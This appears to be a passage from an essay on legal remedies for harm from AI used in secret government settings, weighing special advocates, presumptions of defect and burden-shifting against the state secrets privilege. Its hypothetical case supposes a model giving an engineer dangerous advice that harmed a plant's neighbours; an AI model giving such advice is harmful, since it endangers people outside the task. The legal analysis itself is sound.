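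The legal part of this gap has already affected people, including the widows in *Reynolds* and the men who sued Jeppesen Dataplan, though neither case involved AI. The evidence for AI is more limited. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used its deployed model. Because AI failures can stay secret, the absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened.

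One remedy is to let someone with a security clearance examine the evidence on the victims' behalf. Since 2013, British judges have been able to consider secret evidence in some civil cases without showing it to the other side. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the excluded party's interests. In the plant case, a special advocate could read the test plan and point out to the judge that it omitted the reactor.

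Many lawyers dislike this procedure because people can't answer evidence they never see, and special advocates who have read the secret material usually can't discuss it freely with the people they represent. This objection is strongest when a government uses secret evidence to defeat a claim. An American version could allow such evidence only in support of the injured person, who would otherwise risk having the whole case dismissed.

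Congress could also shift the burden of proof. Hilbert describes a rule under which courts would presume that an AI system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care. Similarly, when the government withholds test records, courts could presume that the testing was careless unless officials proved otherwise to a judge in private.

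The government would fear that weak claims could force it to choose between paying and revealing secrets, so claimants should first have to show, from public evidence, that the model probably gave the dangerous advice. The neighbours could do that by downloading the weights and asking the model the engineer's question themselves. If the model never left a classified network, the special advocate would have to ask the question for them.
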